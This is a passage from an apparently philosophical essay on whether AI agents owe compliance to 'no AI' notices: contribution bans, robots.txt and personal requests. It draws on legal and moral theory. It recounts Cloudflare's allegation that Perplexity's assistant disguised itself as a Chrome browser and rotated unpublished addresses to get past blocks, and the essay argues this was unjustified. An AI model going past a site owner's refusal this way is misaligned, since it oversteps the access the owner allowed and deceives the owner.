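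The argument is much stronger when a user wants to send an AI patch, as in case A. A user who wants the fix in the next release is asking for the maintainers' attention. That attention is available partly because other contributors have obeyed the ban, writing code by hand that they could have generated in minutes. Someone who slips in an AI patch benefits from their restraint without exercising any. The small effect of a single patch would not excuse this. Simmons discusses a ban on watering lawns in the evening where half the residents could water theirs without lowering the pressure, and thinks it would still be unfair for one of them to do so.

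The duty could fail if either of two conditions is not met. Tosi notes that participants must have had a chance to know the rules, and a user who has never seen the ban might not have that chance until the agent finds it. The rules must also be reasonably fair, and a ban might not be if it shuts out people who need machine translation to take part, as the one on r/opensource reportedly did.

Fair play is a weaker reason to comply in case B. A publisher who puts an article online provides a benefit, but the article's readers aren't restraining themselves for one another's sake. Tosi quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a street musician, in which a passer-by who stops to listen and pays nothing may be selfish but violates no obligation. Someone who reads the article for free seems to be in the same position. A cooperative scheme might exist among the companies that run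 crawlers, if their restraint encourages owners to leave pages open. An operator that ignored robots.txt would then exploit the others' restraint. But Google and OpenAI promise no such restraint for user-triggered fetches, so there is little for an operator to exploit in those cases.

Even in case A, the agent isn't in Jones's position. It doesn't want the fix or enjoy the software. The benefits go to its user, and perhaps to the company that sells the agent, so it is the user who owes the debt of fairness. The agent has a reason to respect that debt only if agents should avoid helping their users cheat.

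### How much does coercion matter?

These arguments concern what people have reason to do, but people may not act on those reasons. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought philosophers since Hart had been too optimistic that they do. Hart had pointed to the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. In *The Force of Law* (2015), Schauer looked for such people and found few examples. He conceded that law can exist without coercion, but New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law* quotes his comparison that coercion may be to law "what flying is to birds". Some birds can't fly, but it would be odd to base a theory of birds on them, and the same would apply to law without coercion.

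Schauer's conclusion depends on a strict definition. According to *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016), a review of his book, he was interested in people who obey the law *just because* it is the law. Someone who refrains from murder out of horror at killing doesn't count, and neither does someone who pays tax for fear of an audit. That leaves people who think a law is pointless, expect no penalty and comply anyway. The review argues that Schauer overlooked how law can change the facts that matter morally, for example by creating a scheme in which it would be unfair not to do one's part. People can respond to such changes without believing in any general duty to obey.

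Schauer's scepticism should make maintainers doubt that the words "no AI" will persuade many people by themselves. If few people obey a pointless statute that nobody enforces, fewer still will obey a pointless line in a contribution file. But his argument allows that a contributor might follow the ban because reviewing AI patches takes up volunteers' evenings. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of Schauer's book and one by Richard McAdams, Rasmusen (2015) says nobody believes penalties explain all compliance, and questions whether they are even the typical motive. Maintainers can appeal to the other motives if they explain the ban, but mostly can't if they only state it.

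The best-known evidence against the bad man comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in the spring of 1984 and called a random 804 of them again a year later. They asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and petty shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to be caught, whether they considered each offence wrong, and how far they felt they ought to obey the police and courts. Tyler called this last attitude legitimacy.

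In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reports that both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance. The fear of getting caught explained much less. Tyler then looked at people with recent personal experience of the police or courts, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had won.

Tyler's study relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who likes to appear law-abiding may both claim to respect the courts and fail to report a few speeding offences. The second round of interviews helps establish which attitude came first, but a survey can't rule out that something else causes both. In a 2017 review of the research on fair procedure, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who see the police as fair report more compliance, but found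 no convincing evidence that the perception causes it. Schauer objected that Tyler's figures don't isolate obedience to law as such, since most people in Chicago disapproved of shoplifting anyway.

Schauer's complaint matters little for an unenforceable wish, because it hardly matters to a maintainer whether contributors respect the rule as a rule or simply agree with it. Tyler's results suggest that people will follow a rule with weak sanctions if they think it is right or think its makers are entitled to decide. If so, Codeberg's members, who voted on their ban, should get better compliance than a website owner who copied a file. However, Tyler didn't study private notices, and a volunteer project has to earn the standing that a city's courts already have.

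### Norms among neighbours

Personal conviction can't be the whole explanation, because the same person will behave differently in different company. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) explains this by arguing that most people's preference for following a norm is *conditional* rather than fixed. They prefer to conform if they believe that enough other people do, and that enough other people think they ought to. Some people must also believe that others might punish them if they don't. When these beliefs change, behaviour can change quickly, even if nobody's values have changed.

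Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested the two beliefs against each other in 2009 with a game in which one player decides how to split some money with a stranger. They told some players what most people had done in an earlier session, and others what most people had said one should do. When the two messages conflicted, players followed what others had done.

This limits what a notice can do, because a notice tells readers only what its author thinks they should do, not whether others comply. A contributor who believes that AI wrote half the recent patches may feel foolish for obeying a ban on it. A project might get more compliance by showing that most of its contributors already comply. Beliefs about whether others comply could also strengthen or weaken web conventions such as robots.txt.

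In *Order without Law* (1991), the law professor Robert Ellickson studies the norms of cattle ranchers in Shasta County, in rural northern California. A rancher whose cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land was legally liable for the damage in the county's "closed range" areas, but usually not in its "open range" areas. Ellickson found that people often had the law wrong and paid it little attention anyway, although economists would have expected neighbours to bargain with it in mind. Everywhere in the county, residents held that a good neighbour keeps his cattle in and makes up for any damage.

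Neighbours seldom paid each other for damage. They kept a rough mental account of favours and injuries, let small damage pass and expected things to even out. If someone repeatedly let his animals stray, they complained, then gossiped about him, and in the worst cases threatened or harmed the cattle. Hardly anyone called a lawyer. Ellickson concluded that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that serve their common welfare, because they will meet again, hear what others have done and have many small ways to reward or punish each other.

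So neighbours enforced the ranchers' norm themselves, as people do with most rules that seem to depend on goodwill. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* that only a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live by unofficial rules alone. In other communities, people can't settle what the rules mean, can't change them deliberately and waste effort on disputes about who broke them.

Robots.txt no longer operates in that setting. When robot authors still shared one mailing list, several of them probably knew whoever had written a badly behaved robot. Today a site owner can't shame an unknown operator on another continent. Nor can anybody rule on whether a line written for crawlers also covers a page request from a user's assistant, which is the kind of uncertainty Hart had in mind. A software project is in between, since regular contributors have reputations to protect but strangers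 with new accounts don't. Of the three cases, neighbourly enforcement works best in case C, where the law offers the least protection, because the recipient will see the colleague again at work.

### What carries over to an agent

Much of the pressure to follow unenforced rules depends on human feelings. Ranchers dislike being gossiped about, contributors dread public criticism, and people who ignore a friend's request feel guilty. An AI agent may have no equivalent of these feelings. It often has no lasting identity that a maintainer would recognise, and it doesn't run into people in daily life. Its maker has a reputation, but a single undisclosed patch is unlikely to damage it. An agent that followed rules only to avoid disapproval would resemble Holmes's bad man, but would have less reason to comply.

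Other reasons don't depend on how the agent feels, because they are about other people. The maintainers lose an hour whether a person or a program sends the patch, and they know more about their project than either. A user who exploits other contributors' restraint treats them unfairly, no matter who typed the code. An agent can take these reasons into account if its developers have trained it to.

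Hart's theory can accommodate AI agents because he denied that accepting a rule requires any feeling of compulsion, and Shapiro stresses that people can come to accept a rule for any reason. An agent that reliably followed contribution rules, pointed out breaches and accepted correction would have most of what Hart meant by the internal point of view, whatever was going on inside it. An agent could also have a version of Bicchieri's conditional preference, as a policy of complying where others comply, though developers might not want an agent that drops a rule as soon as it sees other agents breaking it.

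The user still has the human motives for following unenforced rules. Many people would be embarrassed to send volunteers something the volunteers had asked not to receive. But in case A the agent reads the contribution rules and the user doesn't, so a user who would have been embarrassed enough to stop may never learn of the ban. If the agent mentions it, the user can reconsider.

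## Does a stranger's request give a reason to comply?

Many wishes about AI are simply requests with no shared rule behind them, often from people who have never met the agent's user. Philosophers disagree about whether asking can change what another person has reason to do, especially when the two are strangers.

### Requests, commands and refusals

A command creates an obligation, as when a sergeant orders a soldier to march. Advice only points out a reason the hearer already had, as when someone tells you to hurry because the bus is about to leave. Lewis (2018), in *The discretionary normativity of requests*, describes a request as an attempt to create a new reason while leaving the decision to the hearer.

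A command can be phrased as a polite request. Lewis imagines a mechanic who asks her apprentice to please change the oil in a bus. An apprentice who treated this as optional would have badly misunderstood. The maintainers of immich "ask" contributors not to open AI-generated pull requests, but they probably don't mean to leave the decision to each contributor.

Refusing consent is also different from making a request. Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, such as borrowing their car. Except in an emergency, you may not take the car if the owner says no, however useful it would be to you. But if a friend asks you for a lift and you're busy, you may decline.

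People often give consent and make a request at the same time. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, separates the two with the example of a diner who wants to eat healthily. The diner tells a friend that the friend may step in whenever the diner orders something unhealthy, but adds that this isn't a request. Later the diner asks the friend to do it. The first statement makes it permissible for the friend to step in, and the later request shows that the diner wants the friend to do so.

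A person's refusal settles the matter only if the act needed their consent. A novelist can refuse to lend you a car, but you don't need the novelist's permission to dislike the novel. So a no-AI notice works as a refusal only for uses its author is entitled to control. For other uses, it may still count as a request.

### How asking could create a reason

Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, imagines asking a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a topic the colleague finds uninteresting. The colleague had no reason to read it before the request but seems to have one afterwards, which Enoch created just by asking.

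Some ways of giving people reasons are less mysterious than requests. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch describes a grocer who raises the price of milk. This gives customers a reason to buy less, but only by *triggering* a reason they already had, which was to save money. The request for comments seems to do more than trigger an existing reason.

Enoch concludes that requests trigger existing reasons in a special way. The colleague must already have had a reason to read the draft if asked, and the request meets that condition. Unlike the grocer, Enoch also intends to give the colleague a reason, and intends that reason to depend on the colleague recognising this intention. If the colleague reads the draft only because the head of department overheard and would be annoyed by a refusal, the colleague has done what Enoch asked, but the request itself wasn't the colleague's reason. An agent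 that obeys robots.txt only so that the site won't block it is likewise responding to an incentive.

The theory leaves open which conditional reasons people have. Enoch assumes that his colleague has one, but suggests that a complete stranger's request to read her draft might not give someone any reason to read it. Most no-AI notices come from strangers.

### Friends and strangers

Lewis thinks Enoch's account also fails to explain why the hearer is free to decline. If the conditional reason exists, the request triggers it whether the hearer likes it or not. Lewis therefore adds a second condition, that the hearer must value the person asking in a way that nobody has a duty to, such as with affection, admiration or pity. If the hearer feels nothing of the kind, the request itself gives them no reason to comply, although they may have other reasons to do so.

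Strangers' requests can still succeed on this view, but strangers have to get the hearer to care about them. In Lewis's example, Carrie needs somewhere to hide. She knocks on the door of Anita, a stranger, and asks to come in without saying why. Carrie is asking for shelter and, implicitly, for Anita to start caring about her. If Anita does, she has a reason to open the door. Maintainers who explain that AI patches take up their evenings make a similar appeal.

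The drawback is that a contributor who cares nothing for the maintainers would have no reason to grant their request, while a kinder contributor would. Lewis can say that the callous contributor still has a moral duty to respect other people, with or without a request. That seems true, but then the duty, not the request, would protect the maintainers from people who don't care about them.

Geoffrey Cupit goes further than Lewis. His *How Requests (and Promises) Create Obligations* (1994) argues that a request can create an obligation. According to the summary in Mossé's *How Requests Create Reasons*, someone who makes a request places trust in the hearer, who then has a reason not to betray it. This argument fits case C, where a colleague asks the recipient of an email not to run it through AI. It fits robots.txt poorly, because a site owner who addresses every program on the internet can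 hardly be trusting any one of them.

*Shaping the Normative Landscape* (Owens, 2012) treats requests, promises, consent and refusal as tools with which people control what they and others may do or have reason to do. Owens thinks this control is valuable in itself and not just as a way of getting things. That would explain why maintainers might object to an undisclosed AI patch even if it were flawless, since someone else has made a decision that the maintainers wanted to make.

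Mossé offers the most useful account of requests from strangers. You don't have to help every lost person you see in the subway, because the duty to help others is an *imperfect duty*, which means you decide when and how to fulfil it. But you can then always tell yourself you'll help the next person. If a lost stranger asks you for directions, you can no longer use that excuse, and you must either help or have some reason for not helping this time. On this view, requests are valuable because they make people better at fulfilling duties they already have.

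A stranger's request doesn't always give you a new reason to comply. A request to risk your life gives you none, because the duty to help doesn't demand that much. Mossé also considers a stranger who asks you to spend five minutes picking up litter on your next hike. You may have a duty to respect nature, but you probably don't owe it to that stranger, so the request may give you no further reason to pick up the litter.

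No-AI notices divide along the same line. Some maintainers ask contributors to spare their time, which is a request for consideration towards the maintainers themselves. Others ask people to avoid AI because AI companies harm society, and they are closer to the stranger with the litter. If they are right about the companies, the contributor's reason to avoid AI comes from the harm and would exist without the notice.

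### Is a request just information?

Weltman thinks all these theories overstate what a request does. If you ask me for the salt, I learn that you want it, and that gives me a reason to pass it. I would have had the same reason if I had learned this some other way. On this view, a request never creates a reason by itself and is only evidence of what somebody wants and how much.

In Lewis's counterexample, Sioned is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage her campaign. Ffion knows this, and Sioned knows that she knows, but Ffion hasn't offered. When Sioned finally asks, something seems to change, although Ffion has apparently learned nothing. Weltman replies that people in such cases almost always learn something. A person who asks a housemate to clean a litter box they both know is dirty reveals annoyance, or worry, or at least that the matter has become serious enough to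 mention. Ffion might likewise learn from Sioned's request how badly she wants the help.

Weltman's reply is persuasive for no-AI notices, because an agent often first learns of the author's wish from the notice. But the theories differ about thoughtless or insincere requests. Weltman imagines someone who asks for a book only because a third person has offered them $5 to ask. A hearer who doesn't know about the money reasonably hands over the book, but would have no reason to if they knew. A robots.txt file pasted from a template is somewhat similar, since its owner may never have intended to give a reader's assistant a reason to do anything. It may therefore not be a request at all by Enoch's test. By Weltman's, it is weak evidence of a wish, and weaker once the agent recognises the template.

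Weltman's view also covers unstated wishes. If maintainers have complained in public about AI patches but never written a rule, an agent that knows this has much the same evidence of their wishes as it would get from a notice. Similarly, someone who writes about a death in the family doesn't need to ask for a human reply. Theories that say the act of asking creates the reason need another explanation for these cases.

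### Standing

Even a sincere request may concern something that isn't the speaker's business. Someone has *standing* on a matter if they are entitled to decide it, or at least to ask others to comply. For example, the owner of a garden open to visitors may ban dogs and picnics and close the gate at four, and visitors who dislike these terms can stay away. But the owner has no say in what visitors think of the roses after they leave, or in whether they describe them to a friend.

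Generosity gives people less standing to make requests than they sometimes assume. In *Standing, Requesting, and Wronging*, Laskowski and Silver describe a woman named Aoife who pays for much of her son's wedding and then asks the couple to play traditional Irish music, which they don't like. Her money makes the request seem acceptable, but Laskowski and Silver think it is wrong because the day belongs to the couple. They also discuss someone who gives a friend a $15 music gift card and asks him to spend it on a particular U2 album. They accept that there are norms against making requests about how people use gifts, which could explain why this request is wrong, but they doubt that these norms explain every case.

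An article that a publisher has made freely available is something like the gift card. Readers may skim it, translate it or have someone read it aloud to them. The comparison isn't exact, because a publisher who shows advertisements hopes for something in return, but that hope doesn't give the publisher a right to decide how people read.

### Wishes about what other people do

Ronald Dworkin and the economist Amartya Sen both found serious problems with counting everyone's wishes equally, regardless of standing, even though that might seem fairer.

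In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguishes *personal preferences*, about what you will have or do, from *external preferences*, about what other people will have or do. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think theatre is immoral. Dworkin calls counting those votes double counting, because swimmers then benefit from other people's approval as well as from their own preferences.

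Hart objected that every resident still counts once, so leaving out some of their preferences would be undercounting. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's underlying worry still applies, because under such a system your chance of living as you like depends partly on whether your neighbours approve of you.

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows that counting such wishes can clash with even a very small amount of personal freedom. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people who might read it, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

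| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Two principles seem harmless here. The first is that people should decide about their own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. The second principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by this principle Prude reading it is better.

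Together, these judgements form a circle. Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Whatever happens, something else should have happened according to one of the principles.

The circle depends on each man caring what the other reads. If they cared only about their own reading, Prude would leave the book alone, Lewd would read it, and there would be no conflict. They could also agree that Prude will read it and Lewd will abstain. Each would then have given his word, whereas someone who merely comes across a notice has promised nothing. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people having values that respect each other's personal choices.

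People may have wishes about each other's use of AI. A novelist may want no reader to use AI on her books, while an enthusiast wants every novelist to write with it. If both wishes are binding, neither person decides whether to use AI in their own reading or writing.

Dworkin and Sen were writing about how a society should choose, so neither argument rules out kindness. You may still skip the steak because a vegetarian friend asks you to. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences also doesn't settle who has standing to make a demand. A publisher who loses advertising income to AI summaries has a personal stake in what readers do, so the publisher's wish isn't purely external. But a café owner also loses money when people make coffee at home, and that stake doesn't give the owner standing to tell them to stop.

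### The three cases

In case A, where a software project bans AI contributions, the maintainers' standing is strong. Anyone may write a patch, but adding it to the project requires the maintainers' permission, and they have refused permission for patches written by AI, just as a photography club might accept only prints from film. If the agent submits a patch without disclosing its role and the maintainers accept it, their acceptance counts for little as consent, because it depends on a mistake about the one thing they said would make them refuse.

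A project's maintainers have neither authority nor standing over what a user does with their own copy of the software. The maintainers of stb exclude even bug reports that an AI has analysed, and they are entitled to refuse to read one. They have no comparable say over whether a user runs an AI on a private copy to find the bug, since the software is free for anyone to study.

Case B, in which robots.txt disallows the assistant's fetcher, combines the owner's wish that the assistant not fetch the page with a wish that it not summarize the article. The owner controls the server and may decide which programs it answers, but doesn't control how a reader uses a published article. If the user instead opened the article in a browser and pasted the text into the assistant, the assistant would never contact the server, yet an owner worried about lost readers would be just as unhappy. So far as the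 owner objects to the summary, control of the server does little to support the objection. The owner does have some claim against the fetch itself, but serving a single page takes almost no resources.

In case C, the colleague has little standing to control how the recipient reads a message already in the recipient's inbox. But the colleague's request is the strongest of the three, because the recipient knows the colleague, probably values them, and can grant it by reading for a few minutes. Both Lewis and Cupit would say the recipient has a reason to comply, though the recipient may not have noticed the request before asking for a summary.

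Confidentiality can be a separate reason to comply. Using an AI service to read an email usually sends its contents to another company, and a colleague who has shared a client's secret may be entitled to refuse that. The recipient could remove this worry by using a model that runs entirely on their own computer. If the colleague would still object, they are objecting to how the recipient reads the email, which they can only request that the recipient change.

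### Could anyone burden anyone?

If every stated wish deserves some weight, people can impose on each other just by stating wishes, which takes little effort. A shop could ask agents not to compare its prices with anyone else's. A politician's office could ask that no AI check its claims. An agent might find a request on every page it opened, and even if each counted for little, together they could prevent the agent from doing its job. People would also learn to exaggerate, since the most strongly worded notice would get the most weight.

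This objection defeats the idea that every wish counts, whether equally or only to some degree. It is much weaker against the view that a wish's weight depends on the requester's standing, what is at stake for them, and the burden of complying. The shop has no standing over whether customers compare prices, so its request gets no weight, however large its losses. The volunteers in case A have standing over their project and real work at stake, and the user loses little by complying because they can keep the fix in a private copy. In other cases, the burden of complying can be a reason to refuse. If a blind user relies on an AI to describe the images on a public web page, the owner's general dislike of AI is a poor reason to leave the user without a description.

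Mossé adds three limits on the force of requests. A second request with the same content doesn't create a second reason, so posting the same notice on a thousand pages gives no more reason to comply than posting it once. A friend who constantly asks for help but never gives any may lose the standing to have further requests taken seriously. And people may adopt a sensible policy instead of weighing every request, as donors do when they choose their charities at home and then walk past collectors outside the supermarket.

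Mossé concedes that even legitimate requests can burden people unfairly. Students ask female teachers for emotional support more often than they ask male teachers, and Mossé thinks part of the unfairness is that these requests give the women real reasons to help. Requests could unfairly burden considerate users, and agents that take requests seriously, in a similar way.

Flexible weights also leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. An agent working for a user often has only a line or two to go on, and may be too quick to decide that a stranger has no standing or that the stakes are low. People who post notices can help by writing down what they are refusing and why. An agent that reads "We don't accept AI-written patches because three of us review everything in our spare time" can tell that the decision belongs to the reviewers, that a breach would take up their spare time,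 and that the user's private copy isn't the problem.

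## Does acting for a user exempt an agent from a notice?

An AI company can accept that some notices deserve weight but argue that they don't apply to its assistant, because the assistant only stands in for a person who could have opened the page anyway. If this is right, no one would need to weigh the owner's refusal in case B, where a site's robots.txt disallows the assistant's fetcher by name.

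### The proxy argument

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user may read the page.
2. When the agent fetches the page, it does only what the user asked.
3. Whatever a person may do, they may have an agent do for them.
4. So the agent may read the page too.

Companies rarely state the premise about delegation, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The most careful version is in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, where Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should have the same presumption of access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". Anyone can browse a public page anonymously, so their agent can too. A subscriber's agent can use the subscription. Nobody may copy a million pages for resale, with or without an agent. Bandara and colleagues conclude that sites shouldn't block agents outright when the people behind them would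 be welcome, though sites may limit how fast each agent makes requests. They make exceptions for training commercial models and for gathering content on behalf of many users, because no human visitor does anything comparable. They also want each agent to declare which system it is, whom it represents and what the request is for.

Web engineers called browsers "user agents" long before AI assistants existed. *User Agents*, a note from the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), explains that such software works for its user and puts the user first when interests conflict. An earlier W3C draft counted generative AI systems that summarise websites as possible user agents. But putting the user first still leaves room for other people's interests to count.

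### Cloudflare's accusation and Perplexity's reply

The best-known defence of this exemption came out of a dispute in August 2025, when Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, accused Perplexity of evading site owners' refusals. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from Cloudflare customers who had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots with firewall rules. Perplexity could apparently still access their content.

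Cloudflare's staff tested Perplexity by buying new domains that no search engine had indexed. They put up a robots.txt that disallowed everything and blocked Perplexity's declared bots, but Perplexity still answered questions about the sites in detail. Corral and colleagues say that when a site blocked the declared bots, requests arrived from software posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac, from changing internet addresses that Perplexity had not published. They counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher, Perplexity-User. When they ran the same test on ChatGPT, its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped.

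Perplexity answered the next day in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). It argued that a crawler collects millions of pages whether or not anybody wants them, whereas its assistant fetches a page because a person has just asked a question. It said the assistant uses the page immediately, doesn't store it or train on it, and so "works just like a human assistant" who looks something up. It also argued that if infrastructure companies could block such tools, people's access to the web would depend on whether those companies approved of their software.

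Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. It claimed that the disguised requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* reported that the reply "doesn't dispute the core claim". That is a little unfair, since Perplexity denied responsibility for nearly all of the disguised traffic. Still, 45,000 requests a day would be far more than enough to account for the few in Cloudflare's test.

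Even a sound proxy argument wouldn't justify disguising an agent to get around a block, as Cloudflare alleged Perplexity did. If a shop turns your assistant away, the assistant isn't entitled to come back in disguise just because the shop would have let you in. Bandara and colleagues largely agree with Perplexity about access, but they treat this episode as a reason to make agents sign their requests cryptographically, so that faking an identity becomes harder.

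### What the companies promise

OpenAI moved towards Perplexity's position four months later. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation had offered robots.txt controls for all three of its bots, including its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. On 9 December 2025 OpenAI changed the text to name only its search and training crawlers. It also added the warning, which is still there, that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to user-initiated visits. PPC Land takes this to mean that the fetcher will ignore the file. But "may not apply" leaves open whether it will, so an owner can't tell if a refusal will work.

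Google added a fetcher called Google-Agent to its public list on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*. The name covers agents on Google's servers that navigate websites and act on them, such as Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent. Like Google's other user-triggered fetchers, it generally ignores robots.txt. The same list includes Read Aloud, which turns a page into speech, and a tool that makes link previews for chat messages. Reading a page aloud and filling in a form on it may both begin with a user's request, but grouping them is strange because an argument about who may read a page doesn't justify letting an agent submit things to it.

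Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt too, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots honor the file, including Claude-User, and that blocking Claude-User prevents Claude from retrieving a site's content for a user's query. That promise concerns Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers. The company deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to operate, called Claude-Agent, so an owner who has blocked Claude-User can't assume that Claude will never open the page in a browser.

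The companies agree more on training. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that on 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each committed to honoring the proposed shared signal against AI training, and that Anthropic had begun building support for it. At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. The commitments don't cover user-triggered fetches. The companies have therefore conceded most on training, where the proxy argument is weakest because a company collecting articles to train a model isn't fetching them for a particular user.

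### Permission to enter and permission to use a method

A visitor to a museum with a "no flash photography" sign can't get around the sign by hiring a photographer. The visitor's ticket allows entry to the room, but the sign restricts a method, whoever uses it. Delegation often works well under rules that restrict who may do something. If a library lends only to members, a member who is ill can reasonably send a friend to collect a book, because the librarians care about who is borrowing it, and that is still the member.

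So people may delegate what they may do themselves only if the permission covers the means their agent will use. A robots.txt line that disallows an assistant's fetcher restricts a method of access, since the same person can still open the page in a browser. The owner has let that person read the page without agreeing to the use of the fetcher.

A defender of the fetcher can reply that robots.txt was never about visits requested by users. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* points out that the 2022 standard describes crawlers only as "automatic clients", and that most of its clues about the meaning concern programs that visit pages in bulk. The reply is fair for the asterisk group in a robots.txt file, since an owner who wrote a rule for all crawlers may have had no view about one request from one reader's assistant. But OpenAI doesn't use ChatGPT-User for automatic crawling,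 so the author of a line that names it must have meant visits that users ask for, unless the line came from a template. This applies to case B, where the owner named the fetcher.

A rule about methods still needs a reason and someone with standing to make it. A museum's ban on flash photography has both, because the museum controls the room and flashes annoy other visitors. A website owner has less standing over readers, so the case for honoring a notice against agents depends largely on whether an agent's visit affects the owner in a way that a browser's visit doesn't.

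### How an agent differs from a reader

Agents make more requests than people do. A single task may take an agent to dozens of pages, and a popular assistant works for millions of users, which is how Perplexity-User reached 20 million requests a day. An owner whose server is struggling has a good complaint, even if a person prompted each request. Defenders can say that millions of requests for millions of people are simply a readership, which seems right about any one request. The rate limits that Bandara and colleagues propose would deal with most of the excess.

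The owner may also lose the visitor. Bandara and colleagues concede that when an agent fetches and summarises a page, the publisher gets no advertising view and no click, and they put "the value returned to the publisher" at zero. This is awkward for their principle that an agent's economic obligations should mirror those of the person it represents. The reader of a free article contributes mainly by seeing the advertisements and perhaps coming back, and an agent that extracts the text does neither. Bandara and colleagues propose subscriptions that charge by the amount of text an agent consumes, but the publisher in case B has no such system yet.

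Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, which Bandara and colleagues cite, help explain why site owners are suspicious. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. These ratios cover only crawlers, so they don't measure the burden of user-triggered fetches.

A lost visitor also does not prove that anyone has wronged the owner. A reader who skips the advertisements breaks no promise, just like a passer-by who listens to a street musician without paying. But the loss gives owners an understandable motive for refusing agents, and it gives a considerate user some reason to open the page after reading the summary.

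Stored copies are a more serious problem for the argument, which assumes that the page goes to the person who asked for it. If the company keeps a copy and uses it to answer the next user, or trains a model on it, the company is building its own collection, which the first user's request doesn't cover. Bandara and colleagues leave both uses outside their principle. Perplexity's defence therefore depends on its statement that it neither stores the pages nor trains on them, and a provider that can't say the same has a much weaker defence.

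### Browsers, screen readers and the choice of tools

Every visit to a website goes through software. A browser requests the page, rearranges it to fit the screen and may translate it or hide advertisements. A screen reader reads it aloud. If a site's owner may turn away an AI assistant, it is hard to say why the owner may not also turn away browsers and screen readers.

The developers of Apple's Safari browser regard an agent acting for a user as "in effect, assistive technology", according to Cloud Four's *Improvements to web for AI should benefit all users*. In their view, the agent should operate a site as the user would, and the site shouldn't single it out. They were criticising WebMCP, a proposal they thought would give agents richer controls than people who rely on screen readers or keyboards get.

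A blind person may need an agent to read a badly built page, and someone with a cognitive disability may need a summary more than the full article. A website can't distinguish these visitors from others unless they disclose a disability, which nobody should have to do to read the news. It is therefore difficult to exempt people who need an agent without also exempting everyone who uses one for ordinary reading. This is probably an AI company's best reason for not treating every line in robots.txt as final.

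The Safari developers' condition, that an agent should operate a site as its user would, also limits which agents could be exempt. An agent that works inside the user's browser and loads the whole page comes close to meeting the condition. A fetcher on a company's server that takes the text and discards the rest is further from meeting it, and an agent that opens forty pages in a few seconds is further still.

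Cloudflare accepts much of this. In *The age of agents*, it distinguishes a bot that gathers information for its operator from an agent that books a flight for an end user, and it wants agents to sign their requests so that websites can recognise them. Cloudflare and Perplexity agree that the two kinds of traffic differ, but disagree about whether the website or the user should decide if an agent gets access. The user has the better claim when the agent is reading a public page, because a site that could choose its readers' tools could also refuse translation software. This argument covers only reading, so it doesn't entitle the user to decide what other people must accept from an agent.

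### What human agents owe to outsiders

Perplexity compares its assistant to a human one, while the appeals court in Amazon's lawsuit treated the assistant as a tool under hacking law. Neither description exempts it from a notice. If the agent is a tool, the user is the one acting, and a rule about methods applies to the user just as a ban on flash photography applies to whoever holds the camera. If it resembles a human assistant, it should have some of a human assistant's duties, which include duties to people other than the employer.

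A builder who parks a digger on a neighbour's lawn is trespassing, even if the client told them to do it. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US law, states that people who commit a tort are generally liable even if they were acting for somebody else. It adds that an agent is liable to an outsider only for breaching a duty that the agent owes to that outsider. Acting on somebody else's orders therefore doesn't remove a duty the agent already has, but agency law can't turn an unenforceable wish into a duty.

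Lawyers are a harder test, because clients hire them to be partial. Yet the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, forbid lawyers to lie to outsiders about a material fact or to use tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. A comment on the duty of diligence adds that a lawyer need not "press for every advantage that might be realized for a client", so lawyers can show the other side some courtesy without betraying their clients.

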